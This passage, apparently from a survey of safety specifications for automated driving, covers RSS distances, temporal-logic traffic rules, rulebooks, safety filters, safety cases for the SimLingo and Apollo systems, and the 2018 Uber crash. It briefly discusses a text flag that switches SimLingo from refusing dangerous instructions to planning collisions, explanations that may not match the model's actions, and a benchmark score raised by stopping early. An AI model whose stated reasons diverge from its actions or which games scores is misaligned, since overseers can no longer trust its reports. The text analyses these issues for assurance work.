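A harder problem is that braking depends on the road. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum safe following distance for two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared) and the front car at up to 1 g, the minimum is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can count on only 0.05 g, it is 695 metres. Slopes, bends, worn tyres and hot brakes also reduce braking, and two cars on the same road may have different grip if one drives in a cleared track and the other slightly beside it. A car that always allowed for the worst case would leave impractically large gaps on dry roads.

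Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry motorway" or "possible ice on a hill", and proving RSS for the worst case in each. The car may still misjudge which domain it is in, but it can be more cautious when there are warning signs, such as a bridge in near-freezing weather or a ball rolling into the street. This makes the safety argument easier to follow because it separates what the team has proved from what it has estimated. The team still needs evidence that the car identifies its domain correctly, particularly because some hazards, such as ice, are hard to see.

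The RSS proof also uses the true positions and speeds of other road users, while a real planner gets estimates from a perception system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing separately, proposing redundant sensing systems that fail independently, so that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to support a target of one fatality in a billion hours. This argument depends on the failures being independent, as did the one for the underwater vehicle's camera and sonar, but conditions such as heavy rain can affect several sensors at once.

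Hidden road users pose a related problem. A planner that assumed a fast car might be behind every building could never join a main road. RSS therefore allows the planner to assume that hidden road users behave reasonably, for instance that a hidden car stays below some speed and that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not suddenly step out. The assumption about pedestrians keeps traffic moving, but it fails when someone does step out, which is a well-known hazard.

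### Avoiding blame and avoiding harm

RSS assigns responsibility for an accident to whoever did not respond properly. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when a car is already too close to stop, and the car hits the pedestrian, the car is not responsible. Other cases are less clear. Suppose one car follows another at a safe distance, the lead car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the rear car hits that vehicle. Neither car is clearly responsible under RSS, because the rear car was allowed to assume that the lead car would keep its own distance, and the lead car was not part of the collision.

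The fifth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires the car to take evasive action if it can do so without breaking the other rules. But a planner can satisfy RSS perfectly and still be in many collisions if it drives where other people often make mistakes. Showing that the car does not cause accidents is therefore not enough to show that it harms people no more often than a careful driver does. A safety case for that second claim needs data on how often other road users break RSS's assumptions about them.

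### Stating the assumptions in IEEE 2846

IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses the example of a pedestrian beside the road to introduce the question of what a planner may assume. The example is about whether a human driver would expect that person to jump into the lane at any moment. The standard itself, IEEE 2846-2022, lists a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in various scenarios. Developers of a safety model must take these assumptions into account, whether they use RSS or something else.

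This approach treats b_max, a number in the planner's code, as a statement about the world, such as "the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared", which others can dispute or compare with recorded traffic. In a safety case, the statement becomes a side claim, and each recording of a car that braked harder is a possible defeater. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321, 2024) explains how to choose values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops and validate them.

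The IEEE working group responsible for the standard places errors in perception and prediction outside its scope, so a developer could follow the standard in full and still have a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead. The group also states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The same exclusions apply to an amendment that IEEE approved in 2025.

### A traffic rule in temporal logic

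A planner has to follow many rules besides keeping a safe distance, and most of them concern how a situation develops over time. Temporal logic can express these rules exactly because it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules existed. Researchers have since formalised some German rules for motorways and intersections.

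German law requires drivers to leave enough room to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use a version of this rule with an exception for vehicles that cut in. For every other vehicle, it requires

G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O₁₀(cut_in_begins) → safe_distance ).

G means "always", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "implies". O₁₀ means "at some point in the previous ten time steps", each 0.2 seconds long. The formula requires the car to always keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead of it in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last two seconds.

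Without the exception, the car would break the rule as soon as another driver cut in front of it. The exception also sets a deadline for restoring the required distance. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the other car cuts in 10 metres ahead. With the RSS values from the first example, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared for two seconds is just enough. The car slows to 15 metres per second, the gap grows to 15 metres, and the required distance falls from 40 metres to 14.8. A passenger would notice this braking but not find it violent.

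Signal temporal logic, the variant used here, also measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates a rule. If the required distance is 40 metres, a gap of 45 metres scores +5 and a gap of 30 metres scores −10. Researchers also call this score "robustness", but it is unrelated to a network's robustness to small changes in its input. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a yes-or-no result is too coarse for driving because it cannot reflect reasonable deviations, such as briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle.

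### Rulebooks for conflicting rules

Traffic rules sometimes conflict. If a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside a solid line, a car can wait indefinitely or cross the line. A specification that requires the car to obey every rule has no solution in such cases. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes an approach from nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with priorities between them.

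In the simplest example from Censi and colleagues, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can stay in its lane and hit the obstacle, or cross a double solid line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions has priority, so the car crosses the line. The measure of violation matters when every option is bad. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring violation by the energy transferred to the human body, so that a car that cannot avoid an impact still slows down as much as possible.

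The priorities need not cover every pair of rules. In another example, a car can deal with an obstacle in four ways.

| Plan | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind | Yes | No | Yes |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| C: cross the boundary | No | Yes | No |
| D: cross it on a longer path | No | Yes | No |

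In the rulebook, getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and taking a short path the lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle fall between them, and neither is ranked above the other. Plan A is then worse than all the others and D is worse than C, but B and C are both acceptable. If a country decides that clearance matters more than lane boundaries, C becomes the best plan, and if it decides the opposite, B does. A partial ranking therefore allows a scene to have several good plans, which a comparison with a single correct output does not.

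A rulebook can also rank collisions by blame or by harm. Censi and colleagues change the double-line example so that an oncoming car occupies the other lane. Their rulebook gives avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle instead of the oncoming car. They say this captures the idea of RSS. A different society might rank collisions by expected injuries regardless of fault, which would sometimes change the car's choice. Censi and colleagues think national regulation, based on public debate, should ideally settle such priorities.

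Halder and colleagues show that a planner can use a long list of ranked rules. Their list has twelve, starting with the vehicle's physical limits and avoiding collisions, followed by making way for ambulances, and ending with arriving on schedule. They sort each violation into levels and combine these into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. This takes 0.38 seconds on average, almost twice the 0.2 seconds between plans in their driving simulation. The more obvious method is to optimise the rules one after another and never give up what an earlier step achieved. In 1,750 recorded and simulated traffic scenarios, that method failed to find a plan in 51.3% of cases and took 4.9 seconds on average in the rest. Halder and colleagues' planner is not learned, but a team could use the same ranked rules to judge a learned planner's output.

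### Tolerated errors and a fallback

The planner's specification must also state how large the errors in its inputs may be. This is an assume-guarantee contract like the one for TaxiNet, and its numbers can be calculated from the distance formula. Suppose the perception system processes ten images per second and may miss the front car's braking in up to three in a row. The response time then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and the minimum distance in the first example rises from 40 to 50 metres. If the system may also overestimate the front car's speed by 2 metres per second and the gap by 1 metre, the planner needs a reported gap of about 56 metres.

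The perception system guarantees that its errors stay within these limits, and the planner guarantees a safe distance as long as they do. In this calculation, a weaker perception system adds 16 metres to the safe distance each car must keep.

Finally, the planner must always leave the vehicle a fallback manoeuvre that leads to a state that remains safe. The vehicle must be able to carry it out even if the learned planner produces nothing usable. The RSS proper response is one such fallback. Stopping is not always the best one. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) gives the example of a motorway, where a car can hand over to a provably correct cruise controller that follows the vehicle ahead.

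### Proving the rule before deployment

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the RSS rules for following another car in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It proves that cars obeying these rules do not collide in any situation its traffic model allows, then translates the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Monitors derived from the model report where simulated driving disagrees with it.

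The proof extends to a learned planner only if every output the planner produces obeys the rule. VerSAILLE established such compliance for small networks with a few physical inputs. For a large planner that reads camera images or text, checking each output while the vehicle is driving is more practical.

### Filtering the planner's output

*Safety with Agency* (2025) defines a safety filter as a supervisor that continuously monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when necessary to prevent catastrophic failures. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a related design, the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a more capable one when safety is at risk. The network can then remain unverified, because the safety argument depends on the filter instead.

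Filters can compensate for very poor planners. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a filter on a deliberately undertrained reinforcement-learning planner. In four simulated road layouts, the planner alone averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions over five 30-second runs in each. With the filter, it had none. The filter had to keep the vehicle within the road boundaries, which is easier than avoiding other drivers because boundaries don't move.

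Lin and colleagues tested a harder case, in which a large language model chooses manoeuvres in traffic. Their system, SanDRA, describes the scene in words and prompts the model for a ranked list of three actions, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". It translates each action into temporal logic and computes all the positions the car could reach while carrying it out. If no safe position remains at some time step, SanDRA rejects the action and tries the next. If it rejects all three, the car performs a fallback manoeuvre, usually hard braking.

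They compared several versions of this check with DiLu, an existing language-model planner that does not use it. They ran 30 simulations of about six seconds in each of three motorway settings.

| Planner and check | Runs without a collision | Steps using the fallback | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu, no check | 93%, 53%, 77% | – | 117, 95, 102 m |
| SanDRA, others move as predicted | 83%, 73%, 83% | 7%, 7%, 7% | 114, 94, 99 m |
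| SanDRA, others may make any allowed move | 100%, 100%, 100% | 4%, 7%, 8% | 114, 89, 86 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 26%, 27%, 26% | 86, 70, 72 m |

The second row shows that a filter's safety depends on its assumptions about other drivers. When SanDRA checked actions against only the most likely movement of each car, it had more collisions than DiLu in the easiest setting. When it considered every movement its traffic model allowed, it had none. Thirty runs without a collision are weak evidence, since the true collision rate could be almost 10% at 95% confidence. The runs also used only ten starting situations. The argument for safety therefore rests mainly on the proof, which depends on real drivers staying within the modelled movements.

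Avoiding collisions also had side effects. Without traffic rules in the check, SanDRA complied with the rule against braking hard for no reason in only 14 to 16 of 30 steps, compared with 15 to 24 for DiLu. Needless braking endangers the car behind, even if that car would be at fault under RSS. Adding the traffic rules improved compliance but reduced the distance travelled by about a fifth. Lin and colleagues explain that most simulations started with the cars too close together, so SanDRA first had to brake to restore the required distance.

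One SanDRA example shows why a filter needs to rank its rules. A car approached a junction too fast to keep the legal distance without braking hard, which another rule forbade. SanDRA treats all rules as equally binding, so it found no legal action and brought the car to a standstill. A rulebook that ranked safe distance above smooth braking would have allowed the car to slow down and drive on.

Including the traffic rules in the language model's instructions made little difference, so Lin and colleagues put the rules into the check, which took 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o, the language model they used, took 5.56 seconds, almost as long as a whole simulated run, and a smaller local model took 0.67 seconds.

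Newer filters address some of the earlier objections. Most filters take a single proposed manoeuvre as input, but a learned planner may consider several. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) takes the planner's whole probability distribution over manoeuvres and finds a safe trajectory that deviates from it as little as possible. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) accounts for changing grip by adapting the set of states from which a car can still recover, though its setting is a racetrack. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) includes a filter that carries obligations, such as stopping at a sign, from one step to the next and can override the driving model by braking.

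A filter does not protect against hazards that both it and the planner miss. If the perception system omits a pedestrian from the object list they share, the planner proposes driving on and the filter approves. Such joint failures matter over a vehicle's lifetime even if they are rare. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled the planner and its safety monitor as one unit. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in hazardous situations, the modelled probability of an accident exceeded 3% after 9,100 hours of operation.

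### Training and testing against the specification

Developers can also use the specification during training, for example by rewarding a planner for the margin by which it satisfies each rule. This can reduce how often a filter has to intervene, and so reduce sudden braking. It doesn't guarantee that the planner will follow the rules, because a planner with a high average reward may still break one in a rare situation.

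In testing, the specification sets the pass criterion and helps to find difficult cases. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS distances to generate scenarios that are physically possible but unsafe. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes dangerous disturbances in the same kind of logic used for traffic rules. Traffic rules mostly specify conditions that must "always" hold, while test scenarios specify events that "eventually" happen, such as another car cutting in too closely.

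The choice between blame and harm also affects how a team counts collisions. *Senna-2* (2026), which presents a learned planner, measures collisions caused by the planner's own bad decisions separately from all collisions. A planner could improve on the first measure and get worse on the second, for instance by braking so abruptly that others run into it, so a safety case should report both. Engineers can also apply the same rules to recordings from everyday service to find breaches such as Waymo's school bus violations, even if nobody was hurt.

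## SimLingo, a driving model without separate modules

Engineers can write rules for a conventional planner because it works with distances, speeds and lanes. A vision-language-action driving model has no separate planner. A single network takes camera images and text and outputs a path for the car, sometimes with a sentence explaining the path. *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, 2025) describes such models, from those that mainly add explanations to those that reason step by step before they act.

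SimLingo is a research model from the self-driving company Wayve and the University of Tübingen. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained and tested it entirely in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

### From a camera image to a path

SimLingo receives a picture from a front camera, the car's speed, and either the next two GPS points on the route or a command such as "turn left". An image encoder turns the picture into 512 vectors, and a small language model processes them together with the text. By default, the model first writes a comment on what the car should do and why, for example that it should slow down because a pedestrian is crossing. It then outputs points one metre apart for steering and points a quarter of a second apart for speed. Two conventional controllers convert these into steering and acceleration.

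The model learned to drive by imitating a rule-based program that reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. Renz and colleagues recorded 3.1 million samples at four per second, or about 215 hours of driving.

The Bench2Drive benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 metres each. A run succeeds if the car completes the route without an infraction such as a collision or running a red light. SimLingo succeeded in 67.3% of runs, about twice the 33.1% of the best earlier published method in the paper's comparison. Its success rate was 88% in emergency braking but only 54% in merging. Overall, it failed on about 72 routes, or about once every 460 metres. Ordinary driving would produce fewer failures per kilometre, because the benchmark concentrates on difficult situations.

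The benchmark's main measure, the driving score, is less useful for a safety case. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, and hitting a pedestrian halves the score. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian therefore gets 50 points, the same as a car that stops safely halfway. On CARLA's official leaderboard, which uses much longer routes, Renz and colleagues raised the score of a version without language by making it stop after about 2,100 metres, which didn't make its driving any safer. Beyond that distance, further infractions would have lowered the score more than further progress raised it.

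### Where a requirement can attach

In earlier cases, engineers could specify a learned component at its interface. TaxiNet outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and SMIRK's detector outputs a pedestrian's position. SimLingo has no internal list of objects that testers could compare with the real scene. Testers can ask it whether a pedestrian is present, but the answer is an additional output, and the driving path need not depend on it. SimLingo also has no separate planner, so engineers cannot set an error limit on a planner's inputs.

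Engineers can still set requirements for the whole vehicle, such as that the moving car never touches a person. Closed-loop tests can check this, but a failed test does not show whether the model failed to detect the person or detected them and chose a bad path. Engineers can also set requirements for the path the model outputs, such as that the car must be able to stop before reaching anyone on it. To check that requirement during a drive, the car needs another source of information about where people are.

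### Hazards from spoken instructions

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, published in March 2026, proposes a method called RAISE for building safety cases for these models and applies it to SimLingo. It focuses on the possibility that a passenger tells the car to do something dangerous, a hazard that conventional self-driving systems mostly don't have.

RAISE starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a standard method in the car industry. The analysts list five functions of SimLingo: processing camera information properly, reaching the destination, commenting on the situation, aligning its actions with language, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then consider how each function could fail in nine situations, including crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. They rate how severe and how likely each hazardous event is and how well someone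 could control it, and they set safety goals for the most important events. All nine situations are manoeuvres of the car, so the analysis has no separate entries for darkness, rain or pedestrian behaviour.

A conventional HARA covers only what can go wrong. RAISE adds "safe events", which record what should happen when the car receives a safe instruction. The stated reason for requiring SimLingo to accept safe instructions is that it must reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. On a real road, a stronger reason is that a passenger may say "stop" after seeing a child the car has missed.

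The method treats each instruction as either safe or dangerous in its context. This is a useful start, but often the car should obey the instruction later. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving instructor who says to turn left but yield to a pedestrian 12 metres away. "Turn left" can also be safe when the passenger says it and dangerous a second later. A requirement to accept or reject an instruction therefore has to be paired with a requirement on how the car drives while carrying it out.

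### One branch, from the top claim to the evidence

RAISE provides two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones, both in Goal Structuring Notation. The branch on dangerous instructions runs as follows:

1. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its stated context includes the CARLA simulator, a camera as the sensor, and vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly.
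2. The argument divides this claim into goals based on the system's functions. One of them is that SimLingo can reject dangerous user instructions.
3. This goal divides further by situation. One part concerns dangerous instructions at an intersection, where obeying could cause a crash.
4. The evidence for that part would have to show how often SimLingo refuses such instructions.

Renz and colleagues trained SimLingo to make such refusals. They replayed recorded scenes with alternative manoeuvres, checked whether these would cause a collision or break a traffic rule, and labelled the matching instructions as safe or unsafe. The model should refuse unsafe instructions unless a flag in its text input is on, in which case it should output the path described, even if the instruction is to drive into another vehicle. These paths are used to test whether the model understands language and are not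 executed.

The published success rate of 73% comes from tests with the flag on, so it measures how well SimLingo follows instructions, including dangerous ones. Renz and colleagues give no corresponding rate for refusals, which is the most important result for this branch. To show with 95% confidence that SimLingo obeys fewer than 1% of dangerous instructions, testers would need about 300 independent trials without a failure, or about 2,700 to show this separately for each of the nine situations.

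The flag also creates a hazard, since the same network either refuses or plans a collision depending on a piece of text. The hazard analysis assumes that SimLingo is in "action mode". If this means that the flag is off, the assurance case needs a side claim that no passenger or software fault can turn it on.

The study develops only the two goals about instructions in detail and describes the results as partial safety cases. The goal that SimLingo processes camera information "properly" has no numerical limit comparable to SMIRK's. The study leaves ambiguous or hostile instructions, contradictory inputs and the handling of uncertainty for future work. There is also evidence against the branch on safe instructions, because Renz and colleagues found that SimLingo could not follow a command to make a U-turn, which is one of the nine situations.

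Even complete evidence about how SimLingo handles instructions would not establish the top claim, because SimLingo failed on a third of the Bench2Drive routes without any dangerous instruction. Those failures occurred in the same simulator that the safety case refers to. In Assurance 2.0 terms, this result is a rebutting defeater of the claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe.

Developers could also remove the hazard of dangerous free-form instructions by not letting the car accept any, instead of arguing that the model handles them safely. SimLingo drives about equally well with GPS points and with language commands, and the version without any language ability succeeded on 66.8% of routes. However, passengers would lose a way to warn the car.

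### Apollo's trajectory predictor

Baidu Apollo, the industrial system whose planner appeared in the stop-sign experiments, has separate components for localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. The safety case in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* (Odu, Belle and Wang, 2025) covers only the prediction component. This component uses the positions and speeds of detected road users to predict where they will go, and it gives each one a priority of "ignore", "caution" or "normal". Two of the three researchers also worked on the SimLingo study, so the differences between the two safety cases probably come more from the systems than from the researchers' methods.

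Engineers can write specific requirements for the component because it has a defined boundary. For example, they could require that it never assigns "ignore" to a pedestrian who enters the car's path within the next four seconds, and check this on recorded drives. SimLingo may also fail to account for a pedestrian, but it produces no label that a tester could check.

One branch of the Apollo case starts with the goal of preventing rear-end collisions caused by a wrong prediction, which leads to a requirement that the component accurately predict the path, speed and acceleration of other road users. A further requirement limits the average distance between predicted and actual positions to one millimetre, which a car at 36 km/h covers in a ten-thousandth of a second. No predictor could be that accurate about traffic several seconds ahead, and Odu and colleagues do not derive the figure from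 any braking distance. Dividing a system into components makes a bad specification like this one easy to spot, though it doesn't guarantee a sensible one.

The evidence is also limited. Odu and colleagues adapted AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, but used only its stages for scoping, requirements and deployment, leaving out those for data, learning and verification. They assumed that the component had shown no erroneous behaviour and cited integration tests without giving figures. They also assumed that perception is accurate and that all road users act independently. The second assumption is false whenever one car brakes because the car ahead brakes, which matters especially for rear-end collisions.

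Two of the researchers rated their own safety case at an average of 1.28, where 1 is best. Apollo's developers have not reviewed it. The team also had the language model GPT-4o generate a safety case for the same component. The generated case had a semantic similarity of 0.82 to the manual one when GPT-4o was given detailed information about the system, and 0.21 when it was not. The score measures only resemblance to the manual case, so a generated case that repeated its one-millimetre limit would score well.

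### When nobody specified the behaviour in advance

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that traditional safety cases depend on precise specifications, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers of large AI models instead discover many capabilities after training. The safety case therefore has to include a continuing search for new behaviour, and the team has to revise its claims when it finds any.

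When Renz and colleagues tried out SimLingo, they found that the instruction "turn left" makes the car turn at a junction but change lanes on a multi-lane road far from one. This behaviour is sensible, but it is a reason to test the same instruction in many places. A safety case that lists only the instructions its developers expected would miss such differences.

Lee and colleagues also point out that many AI systems have no fixed correct answer to compare with, so developers often argue that a system is no worse than an existing one. This argument is weak if nobody has certified the existing system. The same weakness applies to SimLingo's lead over earlier driving models, since all of them fail often. But failures are easier to identify in driving than in tasks such as writing, because a collision is a failure even when several paths would have been acceptable.

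Another difficulty is that models change, sometimes outside the system owner's control. A car manufacturer can keep a fixed copy of the network on board, but the text given to the network also affects how it drives. Li and colleagues changed only this text for LMDrive, another vision-language-action model, adding distances and speeds and linking each hazard to the planned manoeuvre. The average driving score rose by 31%, but only five of the 16 routes improved noticeably and seven got worse. The software that writes the text is therefore part of the configuration that a safety case covers, and a higher average does not justify reusing old evidence for every route.

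### The model's explanations as evidence

SimLingo has no separate modules to inspect, but a comment such as "slow down due to the pedestrian" seems to show why the model acted. The comment is evidence that the car brakes for pedestrians only if a pedestrian is there and the model slowed down for that reason.

Renz and colleagues generated the training comments from the rules of the program that SimLingo imitates, so each comment states the actual cause of that program's action. SimLingo learned to produce both the comment and the path from images, and it could get the comment right while basing the path on something else. Renz and colleagues warn that a model may report a red light and still accelerate.

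They also tested SimLingo without comments, and its success rate was 64.8%, compared with 67.3% when it wrote them. The difference was not statistically significant, so on average the driving depends little on whether the model writes a comment first. Li and colleagues suggest that the comments may not help because they describe actions without connecting them to the surroundings, but many of the training comments name a cause, such as a crossing pedestrian.

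A more informative test would change the reason and check whether the path changes too. Testers could remove the pedestrian from the image or supply a false comment, which is possible because some of SimLingo's training examples included the comment as an input. If the path changed accordingly across many scenes, the comments would be better evidence of how the model decides.

Comments can still help during operation, since a monitor can raise an alarm when the text describes a stop but the speed points show acceleration. Agreement between the text and the speed points is much weaker evidence of safety, because a network that has overlooked a pedestrian may describe the road as empty and drive as if it were.

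### An independent checker

Developers can instead leave the model unexplained and filter its output, as they can with other learned planners. The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* recommends a filter made of simple, provably safe code, whose guarantee holds only if the sensors work. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include an argument for this kind of safety monitor.

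SimLingo's output suits such a checker because the decision to brake doesn't depend on why the network chose the path. Suppose the speed points are 2.5 metres apart, which means 10 metres per second, and a radar detects a person on the path 12 metres ahead. With the shuttle's brakes, the car needs 10 metres to stop. Only 9.5 metres would remain at the next check, a quarter of a second later, so the checker must brake now.

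The checker does need the person's position, which SimLingo does not provide, so it must have its own perception system. That system needs the object list and error limits that the single network had made unnecessary. Using a separate sensor, such as radar, makes it less likely that the model and the checker miss the same person. The safety case can then focus on a smaller system with a clear specification, although it still has to show that this system detects people reliably.

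Li and colleagues note that rules about distance and speed are also not designed to detect when a model misunderstands a direction or describes something that isn't there. They tested a monitor for one of these errors, a conflict between the instructed direction and the car's direction near a junction. It never detected a conflict in their benchmark, so the tests don't show whether it would work when needed. Combined with the improved text, the monitor made LMDrive's driving worse, because it limited the control commands even when there was no conflict and cut evasive manoeuvres short. Developers therefore have to test the model and the checker together, and count the collisions that the checker causes as well as those it prevents.

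## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Unlike SimLingo, the car had separate components for perception, prediction and planning. This let the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, trace the failure from one component to the next using the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives more detail on the software.

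The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with a lidar, radars, cameras and its own driving software. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. The nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres away.

### From first detection to impact

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
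|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
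| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the steering wheel |
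| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The sensors detected Herzberg well before the impact, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. It did not detect the danger until she was entering the car's lane.

### How a new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Tracking can compensate for gaps in detection, as in the stop-sign experiments, but here the software lost that benefit each time the label changed.

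The lane widths in the NTSB report imply that Herzberg walked about 9 metres in the 5.6 seconds before impact, or 1.6 metres per second. If the software had extended her movement in a straight line, it could have predicted 4.2 seconds before impact that she would enter the car's lane about three seconds later. But it had just changed her label to "vehicle", and it predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds before impact, its new record of her movement covered only 0.3 seconds, in which she had walked about half a metre. It predicted that this "vehicle" would drive along the left lane.

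A prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could still have been early enough for the car to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. At 2.5 seconds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within these limits. It had to start braking no later than about 2.2 seconds before impact.

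### One second without braking

The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking beyond these limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber introduced this delay because false alarms could have made the car brake violently for no reason, the hazard that SMIRK's developers called ghost braking. The operator got no warning when the suppression began.

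After that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. But by definition, braking within those limits could not prevent the collision in an emergency, and a second later the car was usually much closer. It could therefore brake hard only if the other road user had moved or the software had revised its estimate. Engineers could have found this flaw by working through the rules on paper.

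Removing the delay alone would not have saved Herzberg. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. If it had started braking immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the braking force built up slowly. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast. With both changes, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph, with about a third of the energy it had at 39 mph.

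The NTSB accepts that a short suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development. It criticizes Uber for combining the delay with a rule against braking hard when that could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it, which removed a layer of protection.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when a British research organisation restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

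### Requirements that the design would have failed

Each of these design choices violates a requirement that engineers could have written and tested before the crash. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Design choice | Requirement | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A new label discards earlier positions | A change of label does not alter an object's recorded positions or measured velocity | Interface between perception and prediction |
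| Unknown objects count as stationary | The software never predicts that an object moving faster than 0.5 metres per second will stay where it is | Prediction |
| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk have no goal of crossing | For every road user, whatever the label, the predicted paths include one that continues the measured movement | Prediction |
| The car suppresses braking for one second | The delay before braking never exceeds the response time assumed in the car's safe distance | Planner |
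| The car does not brake hard if a collision is unavoidable | The car reduces the impact speed as far as it safely can | Planner and brake control |
| The operator is the main protection in an emergency | A monitor confirms that the operator is watching the road, and the car slows down if not | Whole vehicle and its operation |

To test the first requirement, engineers could replay a recording of someone crossing the road, change the label halfway through and check whether the predicted path changes abruptly. This would not require proving anything about the neural network. The requirement depends on the tracker correctly linking detections of the same object, since a new label can also mean that a second object has moved in front of the first.

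The requirement on crossing can cause unnecessary braking, because a car that assumes everyone will keep moving as they are now may brake for each person who walks up to the kerb and stops. The planner therefore also needs an estimate of how likely each path is. The requirement on delay can be strict at high speed, because at 45 mph every extra second adds 20 metres to the safe distance.

Uber probably already had recordings that would have exposed the problem. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to handle this situation but didn't design the software to do so.

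### What a robustness test of the classifier could have shown

Neither NTSB report describes a local robustness test of Uber's classifier. If the label switched between "vehicle" and "other" because the two labels' scores were almost equal, such a test would probably have failed on a recording of a person pushing a bicycle. This failure would have been a useful warning, particularly if it had led someone to ask what the rest of the software did when a label changed.

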